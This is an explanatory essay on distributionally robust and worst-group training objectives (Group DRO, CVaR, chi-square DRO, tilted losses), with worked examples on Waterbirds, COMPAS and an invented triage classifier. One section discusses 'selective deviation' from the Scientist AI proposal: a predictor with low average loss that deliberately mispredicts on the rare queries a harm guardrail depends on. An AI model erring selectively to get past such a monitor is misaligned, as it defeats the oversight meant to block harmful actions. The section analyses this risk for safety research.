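# Distributionally robust and worst-group training objectives as limits on concentrated error

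## How a good average score can hide large errors in rare cases

A model with an excellent average score can be badly and consistently wrong on a small class of cases, and nobody can see this from the average. Several training methods address this problem. Ordinary training minimizes a model's average error over a set of examples, while distributionally robust optimization (DRO) minimizes its error under the worst of a set of distributions it might meet in use. One version, Group DRO, reduces the error on whichever of a few named classes of cases the model handles worst. Importance weighting multiplies the error on some examples so that they count for more, and tail-risk objectives average only over the fraction of cases with the highest error.

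### Averages, groups and the log loss

A loss is a number that measures how bad a model's answer to one example was. Given n training examples, each with an input x and a right answer y, empirical risk minimization (ERM) picks the model that makes the average

(1/n) × [loss(x₁, y₁) + … + loss(xₙ, yₙ)]

as small as possible. ERM is simply the statistician's name for ordinary training. Every example has the same weight in it, so a kind of case matters to training exactly as much as it is common.

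A group is a named subset of cases whose loss is tracked separately, such as photographs of waterbirds on land. The worst-group loss is the highest average loss of any group, and the worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group. Large datasets usually mix many groups, such as demographic groups or sources of text. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong, 2020) starts from the observation that minimizing the average loss over such a mixture does not guarantee a low loss on each part of it.

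Models that answer with probabilities are usually scored with the log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, measured in nats. The loss is 0.01 nats if the model gave that outcome a probability of 99 percent, 0.69 if it gave 50 percent, and 4.6 if it gave 1 percent. It has no upper limit, and is infinite if the model gave the outcome a probability of zero. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) defends the infinite loss well by comparing the model to a gambler who bets all their money on the wrong outcome and goes bankrupt.

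The log loss is also a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by reporting the true probabilities (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). Even the best possible forecaster has a loss of 0.69 nats for every toss of a fair coin, because nobody can know how the coin will land. A model is therefore better judged by its excess loss, the loss above the lowest that any predictor could reach on the same cases.

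For the log loss, the excess has an exact form. Write t(y) for the true probability of outcome y and m(y) for the model's.

- The model's expected log loss is −Σ t(y) log m(y), summed over the possible outcomes.
- The lowest value any predictor can reach is −Σ t(y) log t(y), which it gets by setting m equal to t. This is the entropy of the outcome.
- Subtracting the entropy leaves Σ t(y) log [t(y)/m(y)].

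That last expression is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. It is zero when the two agree on every outcome and positive otherwise.

### How much error a small group can carry

Suppose the cases fall into separate groups. Let p be the frequency of one group and e_group its average excess loss. The overall average excess loss, e, is then the sum over all groups of frequency times excess loss. No term in that sum can be negative, since no predictor beats the best possible one. So no single term can exceed the total: p × e_group ≤ e, which gives

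e_group ≤ e / p.

A model reaches this limit when it is perfect everywhere else and all of its error sits in the one group.

If a model's average excess loss is 0.001 nats, its average excess loss on a group that makes up one case in 10,000 can be as high as 0.001 divided by 0.0001, or 10 nats. The overall average could come from a model that answers 52.2 percent whenever the true probability is 50 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. It could also come from a model that makes no errors outside the group but gives a probability of about one in 22,000 to events in the group that are certain to happen. The table keeps the average at 0.001 nats and varies the size of the group. Its last column assumes that the error is the same on every case in the group.

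| Frequency of the group | Largest possible excess loss on it | Probability the model could then give to a certain event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.01 nats | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 nats | 90% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 nat | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 nats | 0.0045% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 nats | practically zero |

The rule also gives the smallest group that the average protects at a given loss tolerance. For the same model and a tolerance of 0.1 nats, that is one case in 100. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (2024) treats a version of this as a statistical problem, estimating from data the smallest subpopulation size at which a model still performs acceptably. Lowering the average excess loss reduces the minimum group size only in proportion. To guarantee 0.1 nats for a group of one in 10,000 through the average alone, the average excess loss would have to fall a hundredfold,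 from 0.001 to 0.00001 nats.

The average score gives no protection against errors on cases whose frequency is exactly zero. Waghmare and Ziegel give the theorem that a strictly proper score reaches its minimum when the forecasts match the true conditional probabilities "almost surely", which means everywhere except possibly on a set of cases with probability zero. A model could therefore have the lowest attainable loss and still give arbitrary answers to questions that never come up.

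The ratio e/p is an upper limit on a group's error, not a prediction of it. A model with a low average error may well have its remaining error spread thinly over all cases, and then e/p greatly overstates the group's error. Whether a real network concentrates its error in a small group depends on how it learned, and finding out requires an experiment.

### The Waterbirds experiment

Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset by cutting birds out of a standard collection of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The task was to label each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In the training images, 95 percent of the waterbirds appeared in front of an ocean or a lake and 5 percent in front of a forest, and the split was reversed for landbirds. Bird type and background make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds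 in front of a forest, had 56 of the 4,795 training images.

Sagawa and colleagues then trained a ResNet50, a common image-recognition network, by ERM. It labelled every training image correctly, including the 56. On new images, it scored 97.3 percent on average but 60.0 percent on its worst group. Random guessing between the two possible labels would have scored about 50 percent.

The network can have a high average score and a low score on its smallest group because that group is only about 1.2 percent of the training images. Mislabelling every image in a group that size would contribute 1.2 points to the average error, and the network's actual average error was 2.7 points. Mislabelling 40 percent of the group would contribute less than half a point.

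The background helps explain which images the network gets wrong. Because of how the dataset was built, a rule that classified birds by background alone would be right on 95 percent of the training images, but wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. The trained network did better than that rule, so it must have learned something about the birds themselves, but its worst-group score of 60 percent suggests that it still relied heavily on the background. *ShortcutProbe* (2025), which uses the same example, describes models of this kind as "right for the wrong reasons".

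The test set contained equal numbers of each bird on both backgrounds, because the training proportions would have left too few of the rare combinations to score reliably. Sagawa and colleagues then weighted the group scores by the training proportions to get the 97.3 average. The low score came to light because someone had guessed beforehand that the background would matter, sorted the images accordingly, and made enough of the rare combinations. Training accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since it was perfect in every group.

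Waterbirds is a small, artificial dataset, and its makers chose its 95/5 split. But Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern, a high average score with a much lower score for the worst group, in a large collection of celebrity portraits and a set of sentence pairs, neither of which they had assembled by cut and paste.

### Shortcuts and selective deviation

The waterbird errors came from a shortcut, which *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) defines as a spurious rule that holds in the training data and fails outside it. In the sentence-pair data, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, words such as "never" are disproportionately common in the contradictory pairs. A model can therefore do well on average by relying on these words, but it will then tend to miss contradictions that don't contain them.

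What makes a shortcut likely is that it pays. An easy rule that works on most cases brings the average loss down early, and the remaining cases are too few to push back hard. In some simple networks this is a theorem. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) treats a two-layer network whose correct answer depends on how two inputs combine (the "exclusive or" of logic), while a third, simpler feature happens to go along with the answer in the training data. Under stochastic gradient descent, the standard training procedure, the simple feature competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it. The 2025 study of where shortcuts sit found them spread through the whole network, with the early layers mostly responsible for taking in the spurious feature and the late layers for losing the genuine one. Researchers have met the problem often enough to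 name it several times over, as the title of *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) illustrates. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums and was in fact reading his questioner's posture.)

Selective deviation can also produce a good average score with large errors in rare cases. The model is accurate on nearly all queries and systematically wrong on a chosen few. These few have no common feature that would naturally lead to mistakes, but they are alike in that a wrong answer to them has some particular effect.

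This worry arises mainly in the Scientist AI proposal, whose most formal statement is *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its Predictor is a network that answers factual queries with probabilities. Software around it, called the guardrail, uses the Predictor to estimate how much an answer or action would raise the chance of a specified harm, and blocks it if the estimate is too high. If the Predictor understated the harm on the right queries, the guardrail would let harmful answers or actions through, and if those queries were rare, the Predictor's average loss would hardly change. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar dangerous case, in which a Predictor is accurate and coherent enough to keep its loss low but makes a coordinated set of mispredictions where the guardrail depends on it.

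They think training is very unlikely to produce a Predictor whose errors fit together into a harmful plan, because only a minute share of Predictors with a given loss would have such errors and nothing in the training signal favours that share. An earlier paper on the proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), adds that a theory of the world with a hidden goal written into it is longer than the same theory without one. If each extra bit halves a theory's prior probability, as is usual, ten extra bits cut it by a factor of 1,024. The paper concedes that the threat needs more research.

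Bengio and colleagues prove a theorem that bounds the chance of a dangerous Predictor by the product of two quantities, but they acknowledge that neither is directly computable in practice. The claim that dangerous Predictors are rare therefore still rests on these arguments. They suggest testing it by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar loss. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not establish it.

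Selective deviation is harder to study than shortcuts, for reasons that have little to do with its likelihood. Shortcuts appear by default in ordinary networks and follow a visible feature, such as an image's background, so an experimenter can plant the feature, sort the images by it and count mistakes. With selective deviation, nobody knows in advance which queries to check. An experimenter could train a network to be wrong on a secret list, but this would only show that a network can hold such a pattern, which few people doubt. The open question is whether ordinary training would ever produce one unprompted. The waterbird results are poor evidence on this because those errors came from a rule that lowered the loss, and an error chosen for its effects does not lower it.

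Errors from a learned shortcut can still resemble errors from a hidden aim. Suppose that requests which look harmless nearly always are. A network trained to judge harm could learn to treat any harmless-looking request as harmless, much as an image classifier can learn to identify birds by a water background. It would then fail on the disguised requests that a guardrail exists to catch, even though it had no such aim. Bengio and colleagues set aside harms from honest, uncoordinated mistakes. It is unclear whether this shortcut belongs in that category, because its mistakes are honest but all err in the same direction.

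## Choosing which cases to protect

Anyone who trains a model with DRO must first choose an uncertainty set, the set of distributions to guard against. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016), in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?*, describe the training as a game between a learner and an opponent. The opponent picks the mix of cases from this set that maximizes the model's loss, and the learner adjusts the model to lower the loss on that mix. If the set contains only the training distribution, the game is ordinary ERM. If the set is very large, the opponent can pick mixes that no user will ever meet, and the learner wastes effort on them.

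Designers have four main ways to draw the set.

| Uncertainty set | What the designer supplies | What the opponent may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Named groups | A group label for every training example | Any mix of the groups |
| Inferred groups | A rule for sorting examples, and usually a small labelled sample | Any mix of the groups the rule finds |
| Every subset above a minimum size | The smallest share to protect | Any subset with at least that share of the data |
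| Every distribution within a set distance | A measure of distance and a radius | Any reweighting of the examples inside the radius |

### Naming the groups in advance

Sagawa and colleagues made all their groups the way they did for the birds, by crossing the right answer with one suspected shortcut. In the celebrity portraits they crossed hair colour with sex, and the smallest group was blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In the sentence pairs they crossed the relation between the two sentences with the presence of a negation word. The smallest group was pairs in which one sentence follows from the other despite a negation word such as "never", with 1,521 of 206,175 pairs.

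The uncertainty set consists of all mixtures of these groups. A mixture's loss is a weighted average of group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the worst group. Group DRO therefore minimizes the largest group loss. The model needs group labels only during training.

Grouping is an assumption about what may change. The mix of groups can shift, but the cases inside each group stay as they were. Hu and colleagues suggest grouping by class, by sub-category, or by when and where someone collected the data, because records collected together are likely to become rarer or more common together. Their own version also keeps the opponent near the training mix. For one common measure of distance and a small radius δ, the worst-case loss is then

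average loss + √δ × (standard deviation of the group losses),

where each group counts in the standard deviation according to its frequency.

If the earlier group of one case in 10,000 has a loss 10 nats above everyone else's, it adds 0.001 nats to the average loss. The standard deviation of the loss is about 0.1 nats, so with δ = 0.5, the value Hu and colleagues used in their experiments, the group adds another 0.07 nats to the robust objective. This extra term puts about seventy times as much pressure on the model to fix the group's errors as the average does.

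With named groups, everyone knows what the training protects and can check each group's score afterwards. But someone has to think of each group and label the examples that belong to it, and the law sometimes forbids collecting those labels. Duchi and colleagues point out that lenders in the United States may not ask applicants their race except to show that they comply with anti-discrimination rules.

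### Inferring the groups

Without group labels, a designer can try to recover the groups from the data. They can cluster the examples of each class by the features a network has computed and treat each cluster as a group. They can also train a first model, collect the examples it gets wrong, and give these more weight in a second round of training, as Just Train Twice does. The first model's mistakes should identify the group that its shortcut fails on.

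This only works if the first model still makes mistakes. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained network would have produced an empty list of errors. The list is also unstable because, as Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, which examples have a high loss depends on the model and on the course of its training. Most of the methods they compare also use a small validation set with group labels, so inferring the groups reduces the labelling but doesn't eliminate it.

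### Protecting groups that nobody can name

The remaining two kinds of set need no group labels. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) argues for using one because an unlabelled minority that ERM serves badly may leave, and then drop out of the data. The paper models a service that is retrained in rounds. In each round new users arrive and some existing users quit, more of them in groups with a higher loss. The developers then retrain on whoever is left. A group with slightly worse service shrinks, so it counts for less in the next round of training and gets worse service still.

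In their simplest example, the model estimates a single number. The right value is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the loss is the squared distance from it. ERM returns the average, which is 0 when the groups are equal in size, so both groups have a loss of 1. Suppose a fraction e^(−loss) of each group stays each round, and a fixed number of new users joins each group, enough to hold it at 1,000 when its loss is 1. If chance makes the groups 1,020 and 980, the average moves to 0.02, the losses become 0.96 and 1.04, and after one round the groups number about 1,022 and 978. The gap has grown from 40 to 44, and at first it keeps growing by about a tenth per round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that the balanced state is unstable here, although it is fair.

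They found the same in a simulated classification task, where two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy. After 500 rounds of ERM, almost nobody from one group was left. When the model was trained with DRO in each round instead, that group's accuracy stayed at about 80 percent.

They also tested the idea with people, using simple autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, with varying shares of each. They asked 1,000 crowd workers to retype tweets with the systems' help and rate the systems. DRO raised median satisfaction on the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the proportion who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85, with a slight loss on the majority dialect. This is weaker evidence than a live service would give, because the tweets workers had to copy determined their dialect, and the later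 rounds were simulated from their answers.

The uncertainty set in these tests contains every distribution within a certain chi-squared distance, or radius, of the training data. This distance measures how far a reweighting moves the examples from their original frequencies. If a group makes up at least a share α of the data, a radius of (1/α − 1)² is enough for the set to include that group's own distribution. For a 10 percent group, the radius is 81. The worst-case loss over the set is then an upper bound on the group's loss, so reducing the worst-case loss lowers that bound.

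A radius of 81 also lets the opponent concentrate on any 1.2 percent of the examples, because a distribution that puts all its weight on a subset with share s is at a distance of 1/s − 1. Duchi and colleagues use a tighter rule based on size, under which the opponent may choose any subset that makes up at least a stated share of the population.

They also ask what the opponent may use to select examples. If it can use both input and outcome, it will pick examples with surprising outcomes. If it can use only the input, it has to find kinds of cases on which the model does badly on average. In their toy example, 85 percent of the points lie to the right of zero with a lot of random noise, and 15 percent lie to the left with none. The model is a straight line through the origin.

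- ERM fits the right side and has an average error of 1 on the left. Its error on the right is 0.8, all of it noise that no line could remove.
- The opponent who picks individual examples mostly takes noisy points from the right, so training works on errors it can't reduce.
- The opponent who picks by input isn't affected by the noise and finds the left side. The best line for the worst-off cases is then nearly flat, which halves the average error on the left to 0.5.

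To choose by input, the designer needs the average loss for each kind of input, but most datasets have only one outcome per input. Duchi and colleagues either assume that similar inputs have similar average losses or use data with repeated labels. In one of their tests, 13 people rated the similarity of each pair of words. A model trained with ERM performed close to random on the hardest 5 percent or so of pairs. Training against an opponent that picked individual ratings cut the error on these pairs by nearly half, and training against one that picked by input cut it further.

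The method still works fairly well when the designer guesses the minority's size wrong. In a simulation with a true minority of 15 percent, training for 30 percent gave losses within 1.2 times those of an ideal model at every group size tested. The method handles hidden causes less well. If income or location affects outcomes and differs by group but isn't recorded, sorting people by the recorded input will miss the difference. Duchi and colleagues extend the method to this case, but the designer has to state how large the hidden effect could be.

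### Subgroups hidden inside a good group

Suppose a model has an error rate of 5 percent on a named group, with 1 percent on nine-tenths of the group and 41 percent on the remaining tenth. This unevenness within a group is called hidden stratification. If another group has an error rate of 6 percent, Group DRO will give more weight to that group than to the one containing the failing tenth. The limit from the previous section, average excess loss divided by frequency, applies within each group just as it does to the whole dataset.

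Hu and colleagues took datasets with many classes and merged the classes into fewer, so that the original classes became subgroups of the new ones. On a dataset of letters of the alphabet, a linear classifier trained by ERM had an error rate of 17.5 percent, which rose to 52.1 percent under the worst shift they allowed in the mix of original letters. Training with the original letters as groups lowered the worst-case error rate to 43.0 percent, but nearly doubled the ordinary error rate, to 34.2 percent. The tradeoff might be smaller for a larger model.

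Group scores are averages too, so a designer has to look at how the loss is spread within each group. A long tail of high losses is a reason to read those cases, though bad labels could also cause it.

### Sets that are too broad

Hu and colleagues prove that widening the uncertainty set can be useless for classification. Suppose the final test gives each wrong answer a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0. An adversary who can reweight examples individually moves as much weight as the set allows onto the mistakes, and the resulting loss depends only on how many there are. The classifier with the fewest mistakes on the training distribution therefore also has the lowest worst-case loss, and ERM already targets that classifier.

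In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead of a count of mistakes. Hu and colleagues show that, for models with a single numerical output, ERM could converge to any solution that robust training converges to if it used a steeper loss, one that rises faster on the examples the model gets most wrong. This makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers without making it robust to a change in the mix of cases. In the merged-class experiments, robust training without groups did worse than ERM under the shifted mix on all four datasets, with 60.1 percent error on the letters.

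The theorem about mistakes doesn't cover a model that is scored by log loss both in training and in use. The average and worst-case losses can then rank models differently, and a broad set can change what the model learns. A broad set also makes the model sensitive to outliers, the same problem Hu and colleagues warn about for regression.

A designer can check for this failure by training the same model with ERM and comparing the group scores. If the DRO scores are about the same or worse, the set isn't protecting anybody.

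### Worst cases that fill with mislabelled examples

A mislabeled example has a high loss in any good model, so a method that goes by loss alone can't distinguish it from a member of a neglected minority. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) tested how much this matters on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend, with 5,049 training records. They trained a small network with ERM and with two worst-case objectives. The worst-case versions were less accurate than ERM, on average and on the worst of four demographic groups. Their accuracy also jumped up and down during training while the loss fell steadily. This pattern is a useful warning sign because it means the optimizer was working and the objective was at fault.

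Zhai and colleagues then removed the 200 records with the highest loss under ERM, retrained, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000. The worst-case objectives became accurate and stable on the remaining data. When they flipped 20 percent of the labels in this cleaner set, performance fell slightly under ERM and much more under the worst-case objectives.

Their remedy, DORO, drops a small fraction of the hardest examples in each batch and takes the worst case over the rest. On the celebrity portraits, accuracy on the worst group was 53.9 percent with ERM, 66.4 with a CVaR objective (the average over the worst-off fraction of cases) and 72.2 with CVaR plus the filter. On COMPAS, worst-group accuracy was 68.8 percent with ERM and only 69.1 with the filter. In every case they used group labels in the validation data to pick the final model, and they found no satisfactory way to do without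 them. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that DORO's training procedure is not guaranteed to converge and can fail even to estimate a mean from contaminated data.

I think the settings that worked best on the portraits are more worrying than either point.

With 1 percent of each batch dropped, the best result came from averaging over the worst 25 percent of images. The smallest group makes up about 0.8 percent of images, so the filter discards more images than that group contains, and the worst-case average covers about thirty times as many as the group. Filtering by loss can't separate a rare group from a set of errors. Hashimoto and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2018, when they left open whether any method could be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers.

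Label noise can also mislead training when the groups are named in advance. Jo and colleagues randomly flipped a share of the training labels in Waterbirds and trained with Group DRO, which had the group labels. Worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6 percent with no flips to 72.9 percent with 10 percent flipped and 52.2 percent with 30 percent flipped. The group sizes may explain the drop. About 3,500 training images show landbirds on land. If one label in ten flips and the groups follow the recorded labels, about 350 of these images join the roughly 50 genuine images of waterbirds on land. Group DRO then gives the most weight to a group that is mostly landbirds.

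Jo and colleagues weight each training image by how closely it resembles images with the same label in a small, clean reference set from the rare groups, rather than by its loss. A landbird mislabeled "waterbird" doesn't resemble the waterbirds in the reference set, so it gets little weight. With 30 percent of labels flipped, this method kept 85.3 percent worst-group accuracy. It needs clean examples of every group that matters.

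### Groups that multiply and shrink

A group that is too coarse can be split, but the number of groups then grows very quickly. CivilComments, a dataset of online comments for detecting toxic language, is usually divided by which of eight identities a comment mentions and by whether it is toxic, which gives 16 overlapping groups. Crossing all the identities would give 2⁸ × 2 = 512 separate groups, with an average of about 525 of the 269,038 training comments in each. Many groups would be nearly empty, since few comments are likely to mention several identities at once.

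The gap between training and test scores is larger for small groups. Sagawa and colleagues trained a strongly regularized network with Group DRO on the bird images. Its accuracy was 15.4 points lower on new images than on training images for the smallest group, and 1.0 point lower for the largest.

Overlapping groups stay larger because each comment counts in every group it belongs to, but a failure at an intersection can then go unnoticed. Some methods address this by seeking guarantees over very many groups at once. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) instead add data, arguing that extra weight on a handful of images can't supply the variety the group lacks. A generative model edits an image until the classifier changes its answer. A person or another model then judges whether the feature that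 should determine the label changed. If it didn't, the edited image joins the training set with its original label.

### A worked choice for a triage classifier

Suppose a group of 12 hospitals wants a classifier that reads emergency department arrival notes and marks each patient as urgent or not. The group has records of 200,000 past visits, and 2 percent of the labels are wrong. These figures are invented.

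| Candidate group | Visits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not urgent | 180,000 | 90% |
| Urgent, all | 20,000 | 10% |
| Urgent, interpreter needed | 800 | 0.4% |
| Urgent, serious infection without fever | 600 | 0.3% |
| Urgent, heart attack without chest pain | 400 | 0.2% |
| Urgent, crossed by hospital, four age bands, sex and interpreter (192 groups) | 104 on average | 0.05% |

ERM could miss every heart attack without chest pain and add only 0.2 points to its error rate. To cover these patients, a method that protects every subset above a minimum size would need a minimum of 0.2 percent. But 4,000 visits have wrong labels, ten times the number of patients in the group, so the 400 visits with the highest loss could easily all be label errors. A distance-based set has the same problem and allows even smaller subsets. Hashimoto and colleagues call their method unsuitable for high-stakes classifiers,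 such as those for loans or criminal justice, because the minorities it identifies may not be the ones known to suffer.

Crossing all the attributes leaves about a hundred visits per group and still doesn't separate out the heart attacks. Dividing patients only into urgent and not urgent makes the groups too broad, since the 400 heart attacks are 2 percent of the urgent group.

The first five rows of the table are the best fit because they form a short list of named, overlapping groups. Including "urgent, all" gives some protection to dangerous presentations that nobody thought of. The labels should come from the later diagnosis, not the nurse's decision on arrival. If nurses sent some patients with these heart attacks to the waiting room, labels based on their decisions would be wrong in the group the training is meant to protect, and Group DRO would push the model towards repeating the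 mistake.

Inferred groups are still useful for finding groups to protect. Clinicians can read the visits with the highest loss every few months, correct wrong labels, and add a group when the same kind of patient keeps turning up. If a pattern appears in only thirty visits, the hospitals will need more records of that kind before they can use it as a group for training or testing.

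## Worst-case objectives and how they are trained

Once a designer has chosen the cases to protect, they need an objective that makes errors on those cases cost more. The objectives in common use all come down to a weighted average of losses,

(1/n) × [w₁ × loss₁ + … + wₙ × lossₙ],

and differ in how they set the weights w. ERM sets every weight to 1. In importance weighting, the designer fixes the weights before training starts. Group DRO, CVaR, chi-square DRO and tilted losses compute the weights from the losses, so the weights change as the model learns.

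### How each objective sets its weights

The usual importance weight is how common a kind of case will be in use divided by how common it is in the training data. Suppose a group makes up 5 percent of the training data and the designer wants the model that would be best if the group made up half of the cases in use. Each example from the group gets a weight of 0.5/0.05 = 10, and every other example gets 0.5/0.95, or about 0.53. Only the ratio between the two weights, here 19, affects which model is best.

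Group DRO replaces the fixed weights with a maximum. If loss_g is the average loss on group g, training looks for the model that minimizes

max over q of [q₁ × loss₁ + … + q_m × loss_m],

where the weights q are at least zero and add up to 1. As the previous section explained, the total is highest when all the weight is on the worst group, so the objective equals the largest group loss. If two groups tie for worst, every split of the weight between them gives the same total. Training often ends in such a tie, because lowering the worst group's loss tends to raise another group's loss until the two meet.

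Sagawa and colleagues also tried a version that allows for the larger gap between training and test scores in small groups. It minimizes the largest value of

loss_g + C/√n_g,

where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant that the designer tunes. With C = 2, the 56 waterbirds on land get an extra 0.27 and the roughly 3,500 landbirds on land get 0.03. The small group can then count as the worst even if its training loss is slightly lower.

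CVaR gives the worst-off fraction α of cases a weight of 1/α and all others a weight of zero. Finding them directly would mean sorting every loss after every update. Training can avoid the sorting with an equivalent form that uses a threshold η:

CVaR = min over η of { η + (1/α) × average of max(0, loss − η) }.

The best threshold η is the lowest loss among the worst-off fraction of examples. Training adjusts η together with the model, and an example contributes to the objective only while its loss is above η.

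Sagawa and colleagues point out that this form works badly for groups. The loss inside the maximum is a group average, and estimating the result from a few examples gives a biased answer. Suppose half of a group's examples have a loss of 0, half have a loss of 1, and the threshold is 0.5. The group's average loss equals the threshold, so its true overshoot is zero. But the overshoots computed from single examples are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.25.

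Chi-square DRO lets the opponent choose any weights that average 1, provided that the average of (w − 1)² is at most a radius ρ. As long as no weight comes out negative, the worst choice is

w = 1 + √ρ × (loss − average loss) / (standard deviation of the losses).

Averaging w × loss then gives the average loss plus √ρ times the standard deviation of the loss, the same formula the previous section gave for groups. At a larger radius, the cases with the lowest losses get zero weight, and the other weights are proportional to loss − η for some threshold η.

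A designer can also charge the opponent for moving the weights instead of setting a hard limit. In Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, the opponent maximizes the weighted group loss minus ν times the distance between its weights and equal weights, where ν sets the price. If the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, solving for the opponent's best choice gives weights proportional to exp(loss/ν). Writing t for 1/ν, the whole objective becomes

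(1/t) × log of the average of exp(t × loss).

This is a tilted loss. As t goes to zero it approaches the plain average, and as t grows it approaches the largest loss.

The table applies these rules to five equally common groups with losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 2.0 nats.

| Objective | Weights on the five groups | Value in nats |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 |
| Tilted loss, t = 1 | 0.44, 0.49, 0.54, 0.59, 2.94 | 0.92 |
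| Chi-square DRO, ρ = 0.5 | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 2.4 | 1.10 |
| CVaR, worst 40 percent | 0, 0, 0, 2.5, 2.5 | 1.20 |
| Group DRO | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 | 2.00 |

The tilted loss puts more weight on the worst group than chi-square DRO does, but its value is lower because it subtracts a penalty for the adversary's reweighting. A small training step on any of these objectives is the same as a step on the weighted average loss with the weights held at their current values, so during training the objectives differ only in their weights.

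Soma, Gatmiry and Jegelka (2022), in *Optimal algorithms for group distributionally robust optimization and beyond*, treat several of these objectives as one problem with different limits on the group weights q. If the weights only have to add up to 1, the objective is Group DRO. If no group may have more than 1/(pm) of the weight, the objective is the average loss over the worst fraction p of the m groups, which is CVaR when each group is a single example. The paper recommends this cap when an algorithm has generated the groups, since a few odd groups could otherwise get all the weight. For the same reason, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Approximation Approaches to Group Distributionally Robust Optimization and Beyond*, minimize the average loss of the k worst groups.

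### Two groups and one probability

Suppose 95 percent of cases belong to a common group, where an event happens 10 percent of the time. The other 5 percent belong to a rare group, where it happens 90 percent of the time. The model can't distinguish the groups and must give every case the same probability.

The weighted log loss is lowest when the model predicts the weighted event rate. For ERM that is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14, which gives the common group a loss of 0.33 nats and the rare group a loss of 1.78. Group DRO gives a prediction of 0.5, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. At any lower probability the rare group's loss would be higher than 0.69, and at any higher probability the common group's would be. The next table shows what happens with fixed weights.

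| Weight on each rare case (common = 1) | Model's probability | Common group's loss | Rare group's loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 1.78 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| 19 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 0.77 | 1.36 | 0.38 | 1.31 |

A weight of 19 gives the Group DRO solution, and a weight of 100 makes the common group the worst one. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some set of weights always reproduces the DRO solution if the loss is convex, meaning that the loss of a blend of two models is never higher than the same blend of their losses. But finding those weights requires solving the DRO problem first. Weighting each group by the inverse of its frequency works in this example only because the two event rates add up to 100 percent. If the rare group's event rate were 50 percent, inverse-frequency weights would give 0.3, while Group DRO would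 still give 0.5.

Neural networks don't have convex losses, so there may be no fixed weights on the training data that lead to the DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues give a counterexample with two data points, in which the DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6 and every weighting leads to a worst-case loss of 1. Such numbers can arise if one setting of the model has losses of 0 and 1 on the two points, another has 1 and 0, and a compromise has 0.6 on both. With weights that sum to 1, the compromise always has a weighted loss of 0.6, while the better of the two extremes has at most 0.5. Minimising the weighted loss therefore always selects an extreme, although the compromise has the lowest worst-case loss.

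ERM's answer also depends on how many cases of each kind the designer collected. If the rare group made up half of the data, ERM would give 0.5 instead of 0.14, while Group DRO gives 0.5 either way. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of Conditional Group Distributionally Robust Optimization with Cross-Entropy Loss*, found the same contrast in a simulation with two data sources. As they varied the first source's share from 10 to 90 percent, ERM's worst-case loss changed while Group DRO's stayed stable. Their own method did better than both. It holds the inputs at the mix expected in use and takes the worst case only over how outcomes depend on inputs.

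If the model can use the group, it can give one probability for the common cases and another for the rare ones. Each group's loss then depends only on its own probability, and multiplying that loss by a positive weight doesn't change which probability minimizes it. The best model gives 0.1 to the common group and 0.9 to the rare group, whether the weight on the rare group is 1, 19 or 1,000. Its loss is 0.325 nats on each group, which is the entropy of the outcome within that group.

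Weights still affect how quickly training reaches the solution. Under ERM, the rare group contributes only a twentieth of the average loss, so the model's predicted probability for that group changes slowly. A weight of 19 multiplies the group's gradient by 19. If training stops early, the weighted model will usually be closer to 0.9 for the rare group, even though both models would eventually reach it.

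### Training Group DRO one example at a time

Computing every group's exact loss before each update would be too slow for a large dataset. Sagawa and colleagues instead keep a running weight for each group and update it from individual examples. The steps below apply this method to the model that gives a single probability, starting at the ERM answer of 0.14 with a weight of 0.5 on each group.

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw an example from it. Suppose this is a rare case in which the event happened.
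2. Compute the loss, which is −log 0.14, or 1.97 nats.
3. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η is a step size. With η = 0.1, the rare group's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.61.
4. Divide all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1 again. The rare group now has 0.55 and the common group 0.45.
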